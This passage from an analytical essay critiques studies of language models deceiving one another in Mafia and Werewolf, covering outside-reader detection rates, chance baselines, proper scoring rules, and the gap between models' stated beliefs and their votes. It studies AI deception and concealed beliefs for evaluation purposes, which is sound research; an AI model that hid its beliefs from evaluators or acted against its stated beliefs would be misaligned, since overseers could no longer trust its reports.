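| The player | Everything the player has seen | Yes | The player may vote to match its answer |
| A discarded copy of the player | Everything the player has seen | No | It may answer in character or think harder than the player did |
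| An outside reader | Usually only the public transcript | No | It doesn't share the player's situation |

### What an outside reader can measure

Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, compared how well models and people hide their roles in Mafia. They ran 35 games between ten copies of GPT-4o, two of which were mafia, and added 28 online games between people. GPT-4-Turbo, which did not play, read the transcripts up to the end of a given day, with the roles of voted-out players removed, and guessed which two players were mafia.

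The table shows how often the reader named at least one mafia player and how often it named both.

| Transcript up to | At least one, model games | At least one, human games | Both, model games | Both, human games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% | 46% | 0% | 11% |
| Day 2 | 51% | 57% | 9% | 11% |
| Day 3 | 69% | 74% | 13% | 17% |
| Day 4 | 78% | 63% | 22% | 13% |
| All transcripts | 52% | 59% | 8% | 13% |
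| Random guess | 38% | 40% | 2% | 3% |

Because the models' mafia players were harder to identify than the human ones, Kao and colleagues conclude that the models deceive more effectively than people. The evidence for this is thin. The overall averages count each game up to four times, once for each day. With only 35 and 28 separate games in the two groups, the margin of error on the six-point difference (seven after rounding) could be as large as 25 points. On day 4 the human mafia players were harder to identify, although only nine model games and eight human games lasted that long.

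The transcripts also differ in length. A full model game averages about 29,500 words and a human game about 430, based on the paper's figures for messages per game and words per message. The reader may have missed signs of deception in the model games because there was so much more text to read.

The improvement from day to day also overstates how much the reader learned from the discussion. The mafia kill one innocent player each night, and the reader's written explanations show that it knew who had died. In a ten-player game, a random pair includes at least one mafia player 38% of the time. Ruling out the players killed at night raises this to 46% by day 3 and 52% by day 4. The table's fixed rate of 38% is therefore too low for the later days.

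An outside reader's judgments don't show what the villagers believed. As the outside reader, GPT-4-Turbo might have identified a mafia player whom every GPT-4o villager trusted, or missed one whom they all suspected, so comparing its suspects with the villagers' votes would not measure whether the villagers voted in line with their own beliefs. Even if the reader were the same model as the villagers, it would have no private information, no earlier accusations to defend and no risk of being killed in the night.

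These differences can help researchers compare models. Researchers can give several models the same transcripts and ask each for probabilities, so that all of them face the same lies. A model that judges roles well from transcripts but does poorly as a villager may have more trouble playing the game than recognizing deception.

Reading a transcript doesn't guarantee an independent judgement, though. In one explanation, Kao and colleagues' reader supported its choice by citing several players' votes for the suspect. It may have adopted the group's opinion, as a player might. Removing the votes from the transcript would help show how much the reader relied on them, although the players' speeches would still contain accusations.

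The chance rate can be misleading here as well. In 54 of Mittal's games, DeepSeek-V3.1 read the finished transcript from the position of each surviving player and named the hidden roles. It identified the Jester 25.1% of the time. Dealing the remaining roles at random to the other nine players would identify the Jester only 11% of the time, because only one of the ten players is the Jester. Mittal instead uses a chance rate of 25%, because there are four roles, and so treats the result as no better than chance.

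The accuracy expected by chance depends on how often the reader guessed "Jester". The reader identified villagers correctly 83.5% of the time, which suggests that it guessed "villager" much more often than the other roles. Its 25.1% accuracy on the Jester may therefore be better than chance, and doesn't show that the transcripts contained no sign of who the Jester was.

### A score matters only to someone who wants a good one

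The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that the person or model answering chooses the answer with the best expected score. A model playing Werewolf usually isn't told that researchers will score its answer, and it gains nothing from a good score. Its answer depends on its training and the prompt.

A proper scoring rule is still useful for comparing answers. Among players with the same information, the one whose probabilities best reflect that information will score best on average. But the score measures only accuracy, so it doesn't establish whether the model used those probabilities when it voted or whether it concealed what it believed.

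People's stated beliefs can be inconsistent with their actions even when they are paid for accuracy. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had participants play 14 two-person games with three actions each and say how likely their opponent was to choose each action. On average, participants didn't choose the best action given their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games. They seemed to think more about the opponent's incentives when stating beliefs than when choosing actions.

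This makes the mismatch that Sobotka and colleagues found less surprising, since people also fail to act on what they say they believe. It also suggests that the mismatch in models may arise because a question about roles and a request for a vote direct attention to different parts of the same conversation. However, the participants' games involved no discussion or hidden roles, so the result can't be used to estimate how often a Werewolf player would vote against its suspicions.

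Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker also found that asking people for their beliefs mostly had no significant effect on their later actions. This is a poor guide to how models behave, because a model's answer normally stays in the text it reads before its next move, while a person may stop thinking about an answer after giving it.

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested the incentives used to elicit beliefs in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*. They told participants the true probability of an event and then asked them to report it, so any other answer was a mistake. They graded the answers with a version of the Brier score, and a better score raised the participant's chance of winning a fixed prize. In theory, this makes honesty the best choice even for someone who dislikes risk.

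In practice, participants gave more false reports when they received detailed information about the incentives. More than 40% of their reports were then wrong, typically because they were too close to 50%. Participants were most truthful when the researchers left out the numerical details.

The size and direction of this error may differ in models, which aren't paid and may have been trained on a lot of text about scoring rules, but the same method can test for it. On the first morning of the seven-player game, before anyone has spoken, an ordinary villager should give each of the other six players a 1/3 chance of being a werewolf. Researchers could ask some copies of a model for these probabilities without mentioning a score, and ask others after explaining the Brier score or log loss. If only the second group's answers differed from 1/3, the explanation would have made them worse.

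This test works only while the correct probability is known. Once the players start talking, nobody can say exactly how suspicious a villager should be of A, so researchers can't tell directly whether a report is honest. They can still check whether the report changes when they describe the scoring rule differently.

Using a proper score as the training reward gives a model a real incentive to state probabilities that are accurate on average. But the model could learn to do this and still vote as it did before, because nothing in the reward connects its stated probabilities to its votes. To check whether its votes also improve, researchers would need to record them in games where nobody asks for beliefs.
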